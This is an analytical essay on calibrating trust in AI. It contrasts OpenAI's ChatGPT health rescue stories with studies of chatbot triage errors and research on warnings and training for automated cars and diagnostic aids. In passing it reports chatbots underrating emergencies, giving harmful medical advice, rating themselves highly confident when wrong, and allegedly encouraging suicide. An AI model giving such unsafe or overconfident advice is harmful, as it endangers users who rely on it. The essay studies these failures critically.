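OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes rescue stories, much as Tesla published the drive to hospital in Georgia. *How ChatGPT helped Jason Aten recognize a medical emergency* (2026) describes a journalist who had been tired and short of breath for months. After he coughed up reddish sputum, he entered his symptoms into ChatGPT, which listed heart failure among other possibilities and told him to see a doctor right away. Tests showed that his heart was pumping less than half as much blood per beat as it should. His heart has mostly recovered with treatment,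 and he says, "ChatGPT saved my life." But his wife, a nurse, had already urged him to take the symptoms seriously, and she might well have got him to a doctor anyway.

OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Lauren Bannon, whose doctors had diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis. She asked ChatGPT what mimics that disease, and it suggested a blood test for Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid condition. Her doctor resisted at first, then ordered the test, which came back positive. A later scan of her neck found two lumps, which turned out to be cancer.

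The doctor's resistance is fairly good evidence that Bannon would not have had the test so soon without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT had suggested Hashimoto's, not cancer. That suggestion was correct and led to a scan that revealed the cancer, so luck also played a part in the rescue. In another story that OpenAI published, a father is more careful about credit and calls ChatGPT "one of the things" that saved his son's life.

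OpenAI did not choose these cases at random, and it has many users to choose from. Its report *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) says that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health every day. If the advice saved one in a million of them, it would save at least 40 people a day, or 14,600 a year. OpenAI could then find hundreds of true rescue stories even if false reassurance from ChatGPT killed just as many people. Those who died could not tell their stories, and their families might never learn that they had consulted a chatbot.

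NPR found some bad outcomes. A 60-year-old man who had asked ChatGPT about cutting down on salt took sodium bromide and developed paranoia and hallucinations. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, described a patient with treatable testicular cancer whom an AI had advised to try ivermectin, a drug for parasites. Like the rescues, these are selected cases, so they don't show how often such outcomes occur.

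### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it on triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether somebody had played the symptoms up or down, which gave 960 responses in total. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. Three physicians had decided the correct answers.

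ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52 per cent) to clear emergencies. Many news reports repeated this figure, but it comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies separately.

| Emergency | Responses that were not urgent enough |
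|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 128 |

Across all six emergencies, ChatGPT Health made 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17 per cent. Neither this figure nor the 52 per cent estimates how many real emergencies it would miss, because the scenarios were not chosen to represent the emergencies that users bring to it. The study is better evidence of one way ChatGPT Health can fail. It recognised classic emergencies but underrated the asthma attack, in which the danger lay in how the patient's condition might develop. In one explanation, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide level was an early sign of poor breathing, then played this down because he could still speak in full sentences.

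In 83 of 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home, the chatbot recommended more care than they needed, usually a doctor's appointment, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that it built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had made the chatbot choose a level of urgency after a single message.

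### Newer models and other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 cases, without the variations in race and other details, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They kept the original wording or rewrote the cases as a patient might, and asked the models either to choose one of the four levels or to write an ordinary answer. The table shows how often the models underrated the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies.

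| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Choice of four levels | 17% |
| Original | Written answer | 35% |
| Patient's wording | Choice of four levels | 21% |
| Patient's wording | Written answer | 50% |

The models scored worst in the most natural format, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest. In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued that natural conversation improved the models' performance, but they withdrew that general claim after the new results.

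However, the written answers were better than their scores. When the cases were put in the patient's wording, every answer marked as an error told the patient to be seen the same day, which the graders classed as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60 per cent of these written answers also made the advice depend on something the patient could check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. In a real conversation the patient could reply and get firmer advice, which supports OpenAI's point about follow-up questions. A physician who reviewed some of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department.

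The fall from 52 to 17 per cent does not show that newer models are safer, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health and used only one variant of each case. On those same variants, ChatGPT Health had underrated the urgency of one of the four emergencies, and four cases are too few for a comparison.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test, in which each chatbot received 112 invented mental health cases, with all the relevant facts in one message. The chatbots underrated 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 15.9). They chose exactly the right level of urgency in only 42 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the chatbot, but 97 per cent of their errors overstated the urgency. The newest of these chatbots came out in March 2026, so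 current ones may do better.

In a much smaller test, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergencies to hospital. Britain's official NHS 111 online symptom checker instead recommended a call with a nurse for one of them. The chatbots' result is encouraging, but with only five cases, their true miss rate could be as high as 45 per cent.

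### Ordinary people asking the questions

Patients may leave out the symptom that matters, unlike researchers, who write complete and orderly descriptions of an illness. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2026) studied this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read a medical scenario and had to work out what was wrong and what to do. Most consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

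Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* reports that people using a chatbot identified the condition in a medical scenario about a third of the time and chose the right next step 43 per cent of the time. The control group did at least as well. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, which means much of this knowledge was lost in conversation with users.

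Small differences in wording could lead to very different advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants who had the same scenario, a life-threatening condition that causes a sudden headache. One described the worst headache ever, and the chatbot told that person to go to the emergency room. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and advised rest in a dark, quiet room.

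Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health team, said that this study did not match real use either. People acting out an illness can't check whether their neck is stiff, and they have less reason to persist than someone in pain. But the participants could have the back-and-forth conversation that OpenAI said was missing from the ChatGPT Health test, and they still did badly. OpenAI's stronger reply is that the models were old. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* reports that, according to the company, its GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions, which might have helped the participant with the headache. Repeating the experiment with current models would show how much they improve the results.

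Another randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, compared people's decisions before and after they used a tool. With Ada, a symptom-checking app, the share of correct decisions rose from 53 to 65 per cent. With ChatGPT it stayed at about 54 per cent. People recognised more emergencies after using ChatGPT (91 per cent, up from 68), though the rise was not statistically significant. But they correctly decided to look after themselves at home in fewer of the minor cases (8 per cent, down from 16). ChatGPT seems to have made them more cautious rather than better at telling serious cases from minor ones.

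### Whether people can recognise bad advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could spot bad medical advice. They used questions that patients had sent to an online health service, with replies from doctors and from GPT-3, an early language model. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56 per cent of them as high in accuracy and 44 per cent as low.

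In one experiment, 96 people rated a selection of the answers without knowing who had written them.

| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and only slightly less than the accurate AI answers. In a separate experiment, participants did no better than chance at telling AI answers from doctors' answers.

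The study's title overstates these results. An answer counted as low in accuracy if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so not all such answers were dangerous. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. The first physicians may therefore have marked some answers too harshly, in which case it was reasonable for participants to trust those answers. The participants were also imagining somebody else's illness and did not have to act on the advice.

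In the trial with the symptom app, people who started with the right decision kept it in 21 of the 29 cases where the app disagreed. When they started with the wrong decision and the app was right, they corrected it in only 63 of 170 cases. They may therefore have rejected the app's wrong advice out of reluctance to change their minds rather than good judgement.

Participants in Jones and colleagues' study, by contrast, often gave in to a chatbot that argued for a wrong answer. How sure a chatbot sounds is also little help in judging its answers. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 96 per cent of their answers, including all 23 in which they underrated an emergency.

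### Emotional support and suicide

Some people say that a chatbot kept them alive by talking with them. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty of them, or 3 per cent, said without being asked directly that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Others may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

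But the researchers recruited from the app's list of users and accepted only people who had used it for over a month, so they could easily have missed people who had given up on it or come to harm. They warn of selection bias themselves. The survey also dates from late 2021, when Replika combined its language model with scripts written by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis services. The scripts or the crisis services may deserve some of the credit.

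Chatbots don't always make such referrals. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the research, cites both the Replika survey and a study in which none of 29 chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses to a man who had thought about taking pills. When they added normal laboratory results to his message, the banner appeared in none of the 16 responses, although the results were irrelevant to his risk.

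OpenAI also faces several lawsuits from people who say that family members harmed or killed themselves after using ChatGPT. One suit alleges that it acted as a "suicide coach". A court would have to decide whether the chatbot caused the deaths. Even if every claim is true, the lawsuits don't show how often ChatGPT does harm, just as the 30 students don't show how often Replika saves lives. Estimating the net benefit would require comparing similar people with and without access to a chatbot.

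### People with few alternatives

Many people consult a chatbot when they can't easily reach a doctor. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside normal clinic hours. It also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from places over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Wachter, who described the ivermectin case, still encourages patients to use these tools and calls their advice "substantially better than nothing". Some of these people will also die if stories of failure put them off a tool that would have sent them to hospital.

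One of OpenAI's own cases shows how this could happen. Ayrin Santoso of San Francisco asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost some of her sight. The family had blamed tiredness. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, found it was high and went to hospital, and she has since recovered 95 per cent of the vision in the affected eye. The account comes from the company, but it supports the third premise better than Crystal's or Aten's does, because the family had already settled on a harmless explanation. The blood pressure reading also confirmed the warning before they acted on it.

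In most of these stories, the chatbot urged someone to get medical help. The most dangerous mistake is to tell someone with an emergency to wait, and a person who trusts the chatbot because of a rescue story may believe that advice too. To see why the difference between these two kinds of advice matters, suppose 100 people have an emergency and 60 of them would go to hospital on their own judgement, while 40 would not. Assume the chatbot is equally likely to recognise the emergency in both groups.

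| What people do | Reach hospital if the chatbot recognises 50% of emergencies | Reach hospital if it recognises 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the chatbot | 60 | 60 |
| Let the chatbot decide | 50 | 90 |
| Go if either they or the chatbot think they should | 80 | 96 |

Even a poor chatbot helps people who act on its warnings but don't let it talk them out of going to hospital. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because someone who isn't alarmed by a headache may describe it in a way that doesn't prompt a warning. Using a chatbot this way also sends more people to hospital unnecessarily, which wastes their time and money and lengthens the queue for everyone else.

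Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor at Harvard Medical School who researches AI, discourages people from using it to triage emergencies. He recommends using it before or after a doctor's visit, but that advice is less useful to people who can't get an appointment.

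## Telling users about failures: warnings, statistics and examples

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes, which costs almost nothing to add. A company worried that rescue stories make its users overconfident could also describe the system's limits, publish failure rates or show users examples of failures. Researchers have tested versions of all these methods, but often by asking people how much they trust a system instead of recording whether they rely on it.

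### Advice to stay sceptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a general warning on 131 people, some in a laboratory in Paderborn and some online. Participants sorted 216 images into two categories. Some sorted coloured shapes by a rule they had to work out, and others separated real pictures from AI-generated ones. They did this alone in one session and with advice from a supposed AI in another. The researchers had made up the advice. It was right about 90 per cent of the time at first, dropped to 75, 60 and then 45 per cent in three successive blocks, and returned to 90 per cent for the rest.

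All participants learned that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. Half also read that some errors would be obvious to a human, that intuition was useful for spotting the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The warning did not help. Peters and Scharlau measured how well people could tell the two categories apart, on a scale where 0 means guessing. The advice improved scores by an average of 0.85 in the warned group and 0.89 in the other. These estimates overlap too much to show that the warning did harm overall. But when the advice was correct, the warned group gained less from it (1.4 against 1.5), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When the advice was wrong, it lowered scores by about the same amount in both groups. The two groups accepted 77 and 78 per cent of the advice, and the warning made no difference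 to the trust or distrust they reported.

A general warning can make people worse off even if they obey it. Suppose a woman is right 70 per cent of the time by herself and her AI is right 90 per cent. If a warning makes her reject 100 randomly chosen pieces of advice and use her own judgement, she gets 70 answers right instead of 90. Rejecting advice would help her only where the AI did worse than she does, as it might have in the experiment's worst blocks. Participants could not tell from the warning when they had reached those blocks.

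The online participants had to summarise their instructions before starting, so they probably read the warning more carefully than most people read the small print under a chatbot.

### Drivers who knew the limit

A more specific warning can fail too. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The car ahead then left the lane and revealed an obstacle. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues looked more closely at how 76 of these drivers reacted.

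Sixteen of the 76 drivers had read written instructions, and the other 60 had received detailed classroom training. The researchers had told all of them to supervise the car continuously and to step in when necessary, for example if there was an object in the lane. On the track, the drivers sat in a Volvo that seemed to drive itself, with a safety driver in the back seat. The obstacle was either a rubbish bag or a balloon shaped like a car. Drivers could glimpse it about 11 seconds before reaching it, then lost sight of it behind the car ahead until about 3 seconds before impact. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

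Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle. Nearly all of them were looking at the road, unlike Joshua Brown, who had given no sign of seeing the truck. Holding the steering wheel did not help either, since nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel.

These drivers seem to have noticed the danger and waited for the car to deal with it. In an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. A reminder to watch the road would not have corrected that expectation. The drivers had heard in training that the car could not handle objects in its lane, but they had then watched it drive for half an hour without a mistake.

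Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle, 21 crashed. None of the 26 who reported low trust did. This is weaker evidence that trust caused the crashes than it appears, because the drivers rated their trust afterwards. A driver may explain hitting a rubbish bag by saying that she trusted the car, or decide after steering around it that she never did.

The experiments also had no control group, so nobody can tell how many of the other 55 drivers would have crashed without the instructions. They do show that people can receive an accurate warning about a particular failure and still not act on it.

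### Describing a system's limits

Most training on driver assistance systems teaches drivers a list of things the system can't do. The AAA Foundation (2026) reports that earlier research found formal instruction improves drivers' understanding. But DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, notes that studies disagree about whether knowing a system's limits changes how much drivers trust or rely on it.

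In *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*, Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022) compared two versions of an introductory video. Their 134 participants drove a simulated Level 3 car and sometimes had to take over from it. Both versions explained what the car could and could not do. One ended with a reminder to watch for hazards and be ready to take over, and the other ended with the benefits that more advanced cars might bring in future.

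Participants then made three drives while typing numbers into a tablet. Near the end of each drive, the car met a difficult situation, such as a broken-down vehicle hidden behind a bus. The two groups hardly differed in how they watched the road or took over. Three collisions occurred, two of them in the group that had seen the reminder. Both groups looked at the road less as the drives went on. The different endings barely affected participants' stated trust, although those who had heard about future benefits said they were more familiar with such systems.

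Everyone had watched the same description of the limits and only the endings differed, so this does not mean that describing limits is useless. A reminder about as long as an advertisement's closing slogan may be too little to change how people drive.

The result also suggests another explanation for the findings of the German simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, in which drivers given a favourable introduction took over later and crashed more often. Souders and colleagues point out that drivers given the cautious introduction had practised an urgent takeover much like the one in the final test, while the others had practised on an empty road. The difference in practice may therefore account for some of the apparent effect of the introductions.

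In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions and examples with an AI that looks for skin cancer. Each of 418 people in Britain saw 15 photographs of moles and other marks, along with the AI's verdict, a reliability score and a map of what had influenced the verdict. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, a second saw two high-confidence verdicts, a third saw two low-confidence verdicts and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the verdict.

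People who had seen confident verdicts trusted the AI about as much as people who had seen unsure ones. Learning about the weakness changed how people rated individual verdicts, though not consistently, and had no clear effect on their overall trust in the system. Ventura and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would follow the AI's advice.

This is weak evidence against showing people failures, because the "negative" examples showed an AI that was unsure rather than wrong. Knowledge of the weakness was also hard to act on. Someone looking at a single photograph can't tell whether a small rotation would have changed the verdict, so she can only trust every verdict a little less. By contrast, a driver who knows that her car can't detect crossing traffic can look out for junctions.

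Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than what they had learned beforehand. The set of 15 cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well people's trust in individual verdicts matched the AI's performance, while the introduction explained only about 3 per cent. But most of the performance measures also differed between sets, so even if everybody had always rated the AI 70 out of 100, their ratings would have been closer to its performance on some sets than on others. For the trust ratings themselves, the gap was much smaller, with the cases explaining 6.4 per cent of the variation and the introduction 5.4 per cent. Participants never found out which verdicts were right, which may be why their trust did not become better calibrated as they went on.

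### Practice at spotting bad conditions

Drivers who have been told an automated car's limits must still recognise them on the road. For *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023) developed online training to teach this skill. The training described an imaginary car that could drive itself on motorways in good conditions but not, for example, in heavy rain or where the lane markings had worn away. Drivers read about these conditions and then watched 20 short clips of ordinary roads. After each clip, they judged whether it was safe to switch the automation on, explained why and read the correct answer.

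The researchers tested 96 drivers in matched pairs. One driver in each pair read a nine-page owner's manual, and the other read the manual and did the training. All the drivers judged 20 clips before and 20 different ones afterwards. Average scores rose from 11.1 to 13.9 with the manual alone, and from 9.8 to 17.8 with the manual and training. Stated trust fell in both groups, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between them.

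The improvement from 9.8 to 17.8 is less impressive than it seems, because the automation should have stayed off in 17 of the 20 test clips, and a driver who had learned only to say no would have scored 17. The drivers' reasons are better evidence that they learned something specific. After the training, 39 of the 48 drivers cited worn lane markings as a reason not to switch the automation on, compared with 24 of the 48 who had only read the manual. Beforehand, hardly anyone in either group had noticed the worn markings.

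A simulator experiment provides a better test because drivers had to act on their judgement while steering. In Merriman, Revell and Plant's *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, 45 drivers received no training, the manual, or the online training with an acronym for the steps to switch on the automation. Each then drove in five situations. The table shows how many of the 15 drivers in each group switched the automation on.

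| Situation | Safe to switch on? | No training | Manual | Online training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway in the countryside | Yes | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Busier motorway in a built-up area | Yes | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Potholes | No | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Debris in the lane | No | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Glare | No | 12 | 1 | 2 |

Drivers with either kind of training made better decisions than those with none, and they still used the automation. Those trained online switched it on in 27 of the 30 safe drives. Ideally, a message about failures has this effect, reducing reliance where the system is weak and leaving it about the same where it is strong. Changes in stated trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

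But the clips did not lead to better decisions than the manual. The manual may have done unusually well because people had 45 minutes set aside to read it and had only just done so. Merriman and colleagues cite a survey in which 41 per cent of drivers had never read their car's manual. Clips might have an advantage outside the laboratory if more people are willing to watch them than to read a manual, though these experiments did not test that.

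The results for each hazard help explain why knowledge is not always enough. Ten of the 15 drivers with online training switched on the automation among the potholes, and none of them mentioned the road surface in their reasons. They may not have seen the potholes or may have thought them unimportant. When there was debris, most of the drivers who switched on the automation had noticed the first obstacle but assumed the road was clear once they had passed it. Some drivers in the glare projected their own ability onto the automation, thinking it would be fine as long as they could see the road. One reasoned, "if I can see, so can the automation".

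### A save clip beside a grid of outcomes

Training clips can show where a system fails but not how often. People need a rate to know that, but a percentage alone sways them less than a good story. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the Influence of Anecdotal Reasoning on People's Health Care Decisions*, tested whether pictures could help. Participants imagined that they had angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, and chose between two treatments with different success rates. They also read patients' stories, whose mix of good and bad outcomes matched the success rates in some versions but not in others. The stories influenced people's choices less when a picture showed how many patients each treatment helped.

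These were imaginary choices about medicine, and nobody had to rely on a machine. But a company or a news site could easily put a similar picture beside a clip of a save. Suppose a clip shows the car that Ann, Ben and Carla drove in the earlier example avoiding a truck that crosses its path. That car copes with 99 per cent of vehicles slowing ahead but only 9 per cent of vehicles crossing. The grids below present its record in two ways, with a filled circle for each hazard it handles and an empty one for each failure.

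```
 100 hazards of all kinds      100 crossing vehicles

   ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●          ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ○
   ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●          ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
   ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●          ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
   ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●          ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
   ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●          ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
   ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●          ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
   ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●          ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
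   ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●          ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
   ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●          ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
   ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○          ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
```

Both grids are accurate, but the left one would make the clip more misleading. A viewer who sees a car avoid a crossing truck, next to a picture of 90 successes in 100, will probably conclude that the car avoids nine crossing trucks in ten. The right grid shows that the clip captured one of the car's rare successes with this kind of hazard.

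The right-hand grid would help even a viewer who wrongly counts the clip as a random observation. Suppose she starts out thinking that the car copes with half of all crossing vehicles, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had watched two crossings, one of which went well. If she sees only the clip, her estimate rises to

(1 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 67 per cent.

If she also takes in the 100 outcomes on the right, it becomes

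(1 + 1 + 9) / (2 + 1 + 100) = 11/103 = 10.7 per cent.

If she ignored the clip and used only the grid, her estimate would be 10/102, or 9.8 per cent. Her mistake about the clip now shifts her estimate by less than one percentage point. Real viewers will not weigh evidence this neatly, and some will remember the truck and forget the grid. An experiment would have to measure how closely people watch the road at junctions, not just whether they remember the figure.

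The grid would also be harder to produce than the clip. Few companies publish failure rates for each kind of hazard, and crash reports leave out hazards the car handled well. Someone would have to test the car repeatedly with crossing vehicles, in different light and at different speeds. If the company chose which tests to include, the grid could be as selective as the clip.

### Stories of failure in the classroom

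The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness of AI Harms* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes its use with students on an American university course about AI and society. The study found that exploring the database gave students a better sense of how large and serious such harms could be, and made them feel that safe design and stronger governance were urgent.

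The study did not test whether the students relied on AI differently afterwards. Awareness of harm is a reasonable aim for people who may go on to build these systems, but it is not the same as knowing how much to trust them. A collection of incidents leaves out the occasions when nothing went wrong, so a student who has read about 50 incidents still can't tell whether a system fails once in ten uses or once in a million.

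Incident reports are more useful for showing how systems fail. The Williston and Delray Beach crashes both involved a Tesla and a truck crossing its path, and a driver who reads about them learns to be careful at junctions. A teacher could test whether students had learned this by describing new situations, only some of which expose the same weakness, and asking when they would leave the task to the system. If reading about crashes had only frightened the students, they would be more cautious in every situation.

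### Reasons to doubt a particular answer

A chatbot can warn its user about a specific answer. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested counter-explanations in *Adjust for Trust*, which give one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. In a diagnosis task, for instance, the AI might suggest bronchitis and explain why, then add that another illness was possible.

Participants worked through 30 problems, with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing imaginary patients. They chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower.

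Showing counter-explanations only when trust was above 8 reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10 to 23 per cent, depending on the task, and made final answers 8 to 20 per cent more accurate. These figures cover only problems where the person initially disagreed with the AI, because people who agreed with it almost never changed their answers. Counter-explanations helped less when people saw them every time. With an overconfident AI, people who always saw them did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them. Users may stop reading a warning that appears with every answer, so a permanent notice may also have little effect.

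The improvement in accuracy matters because a message that only made people reject more advice could reduce over-reliance while making their answers worse, as in the example of the woman who rejected good advice at random. But each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public. The comparison also depends on moments when people chose to report high trust, and the counter-explanations could have changed who reported it. Making people wait ten seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance, so some of the benefit may come from having time to think.

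The method would be hard to use outside an experiment. Srinivasan and Thomason had to ask people for a trust rating after every problem, and when they tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour, the estimates were not accurate enough. A driver can't stop to fill in a rating after every junction. She also has only a second or two to respond when a truck pulls out, so she would need any reasons for doubt well before that.

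### Whether failures should be as vivid as successes

If vivid rescues lead people to trust a system too much, one possible remedy is to require companies to show a dramatic crash beside every dramatic rescue. This seems fair, and it would stop companies from showing only their successes. Vivid messages probably persuade slightly better than plain ones, so a table of the system's limits may persuade people less than an exciting clip.

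But a selected failure is no more representative than a selected save. Dana was trying to tell apart two car models, A and the less reliable B. Either maker could easily find one save and one failure to show her, so seeing a clip of each should not change her mind. If she treated the clips as hazards she had met herself, she would take them as evidence favouring B by about 9 to 1, even if the car were really like A.

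Showing failures as vividly as successes would therefore make people who ignore how the clips were chosen trust AI too little instead of too much. It would most harm the reputations of the safest systems, because a car that fails in one hazard in a million would look no better than one that fails in half of them.

Vivid examples are more useful for teaching people to recognise the conditions in which a system fails. A good failure clip would show the road as the driver sees it and pause while there is still time to act. It would then point out the crossing road, explain that the car does not detect vehicles coming from the side, and show the driver braking. It could leave out the crash, since striking details can distract people from the explanation. A second clip, of the same car slowing safely behind a truck in its own lane, would help viewers learn which situations the weakness affects.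 A grid for crossing vehicles would then show them how often the car fails in that situation.

No experiment has compared this combination with a vivid crash clip or a plain warning. A researcher could show each of the three to a different group of drivers and record how closely they watched the road, both at junctions and on stretches where the car performs well. If the crash clip worked only by frightening drivers, they would watch more closely everywhere. They might then tire of the effort or stop using a system that helps them on most roads.

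If a company already knows about a weakness, it can make such clips before anyone gets hurt. Tesla knew what it had designed the braking system in Brown's car to detect, so while Brown was still posting his videos, it could have filmed the same model failing to brake for a dummy trailer on a test track.

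## Letting users experience failures and get feedback

A driver who watches a film of a car failing to brake for a dummy trailer learns that this can happen. She may learn more by sitting in the car at the test track and having to brake herself. She will then remember what the road looked like, and may recall it when she next sees a truck waiting at a junction. She will also know the danger of waiting for the car to act. The drivers on the Volvo test track had been warned, but they had not experienced such a failure beforehand.

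### Practising with a faulty aid

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared a warning with experience of failure. They taught 24 engineering students to run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, identified the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks.

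All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

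| Measure | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that had no alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that had no alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

Students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others once they had experienced a missed alarm themselves. But the oversight they learned from had let conditions in the cabin become extremely critical, which a real crew could not risk.

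Practice with missed alarms did not help against the wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, trainees instead saw wrong diagnoses during training. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings any more often while the aid was silent. Another experiment, in which 45 people came back a week after their training, had a similar result. Those who had practised with missed alarms were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, and the differences in trust that the training had created disappeared during the three-hour test.

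Encouragingly, a failure of one function did not make people suspicious of everything the aid did. But this also means they were unprepared for any failure they had not practised. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function. That is feasible for an aid that raises alarms and makes diagnoses, but much harder for a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

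### How long the effect of one failure lasts

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 students. All of them were told to always check the aid's diagnoses. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail, 2 accepted the final, wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44.

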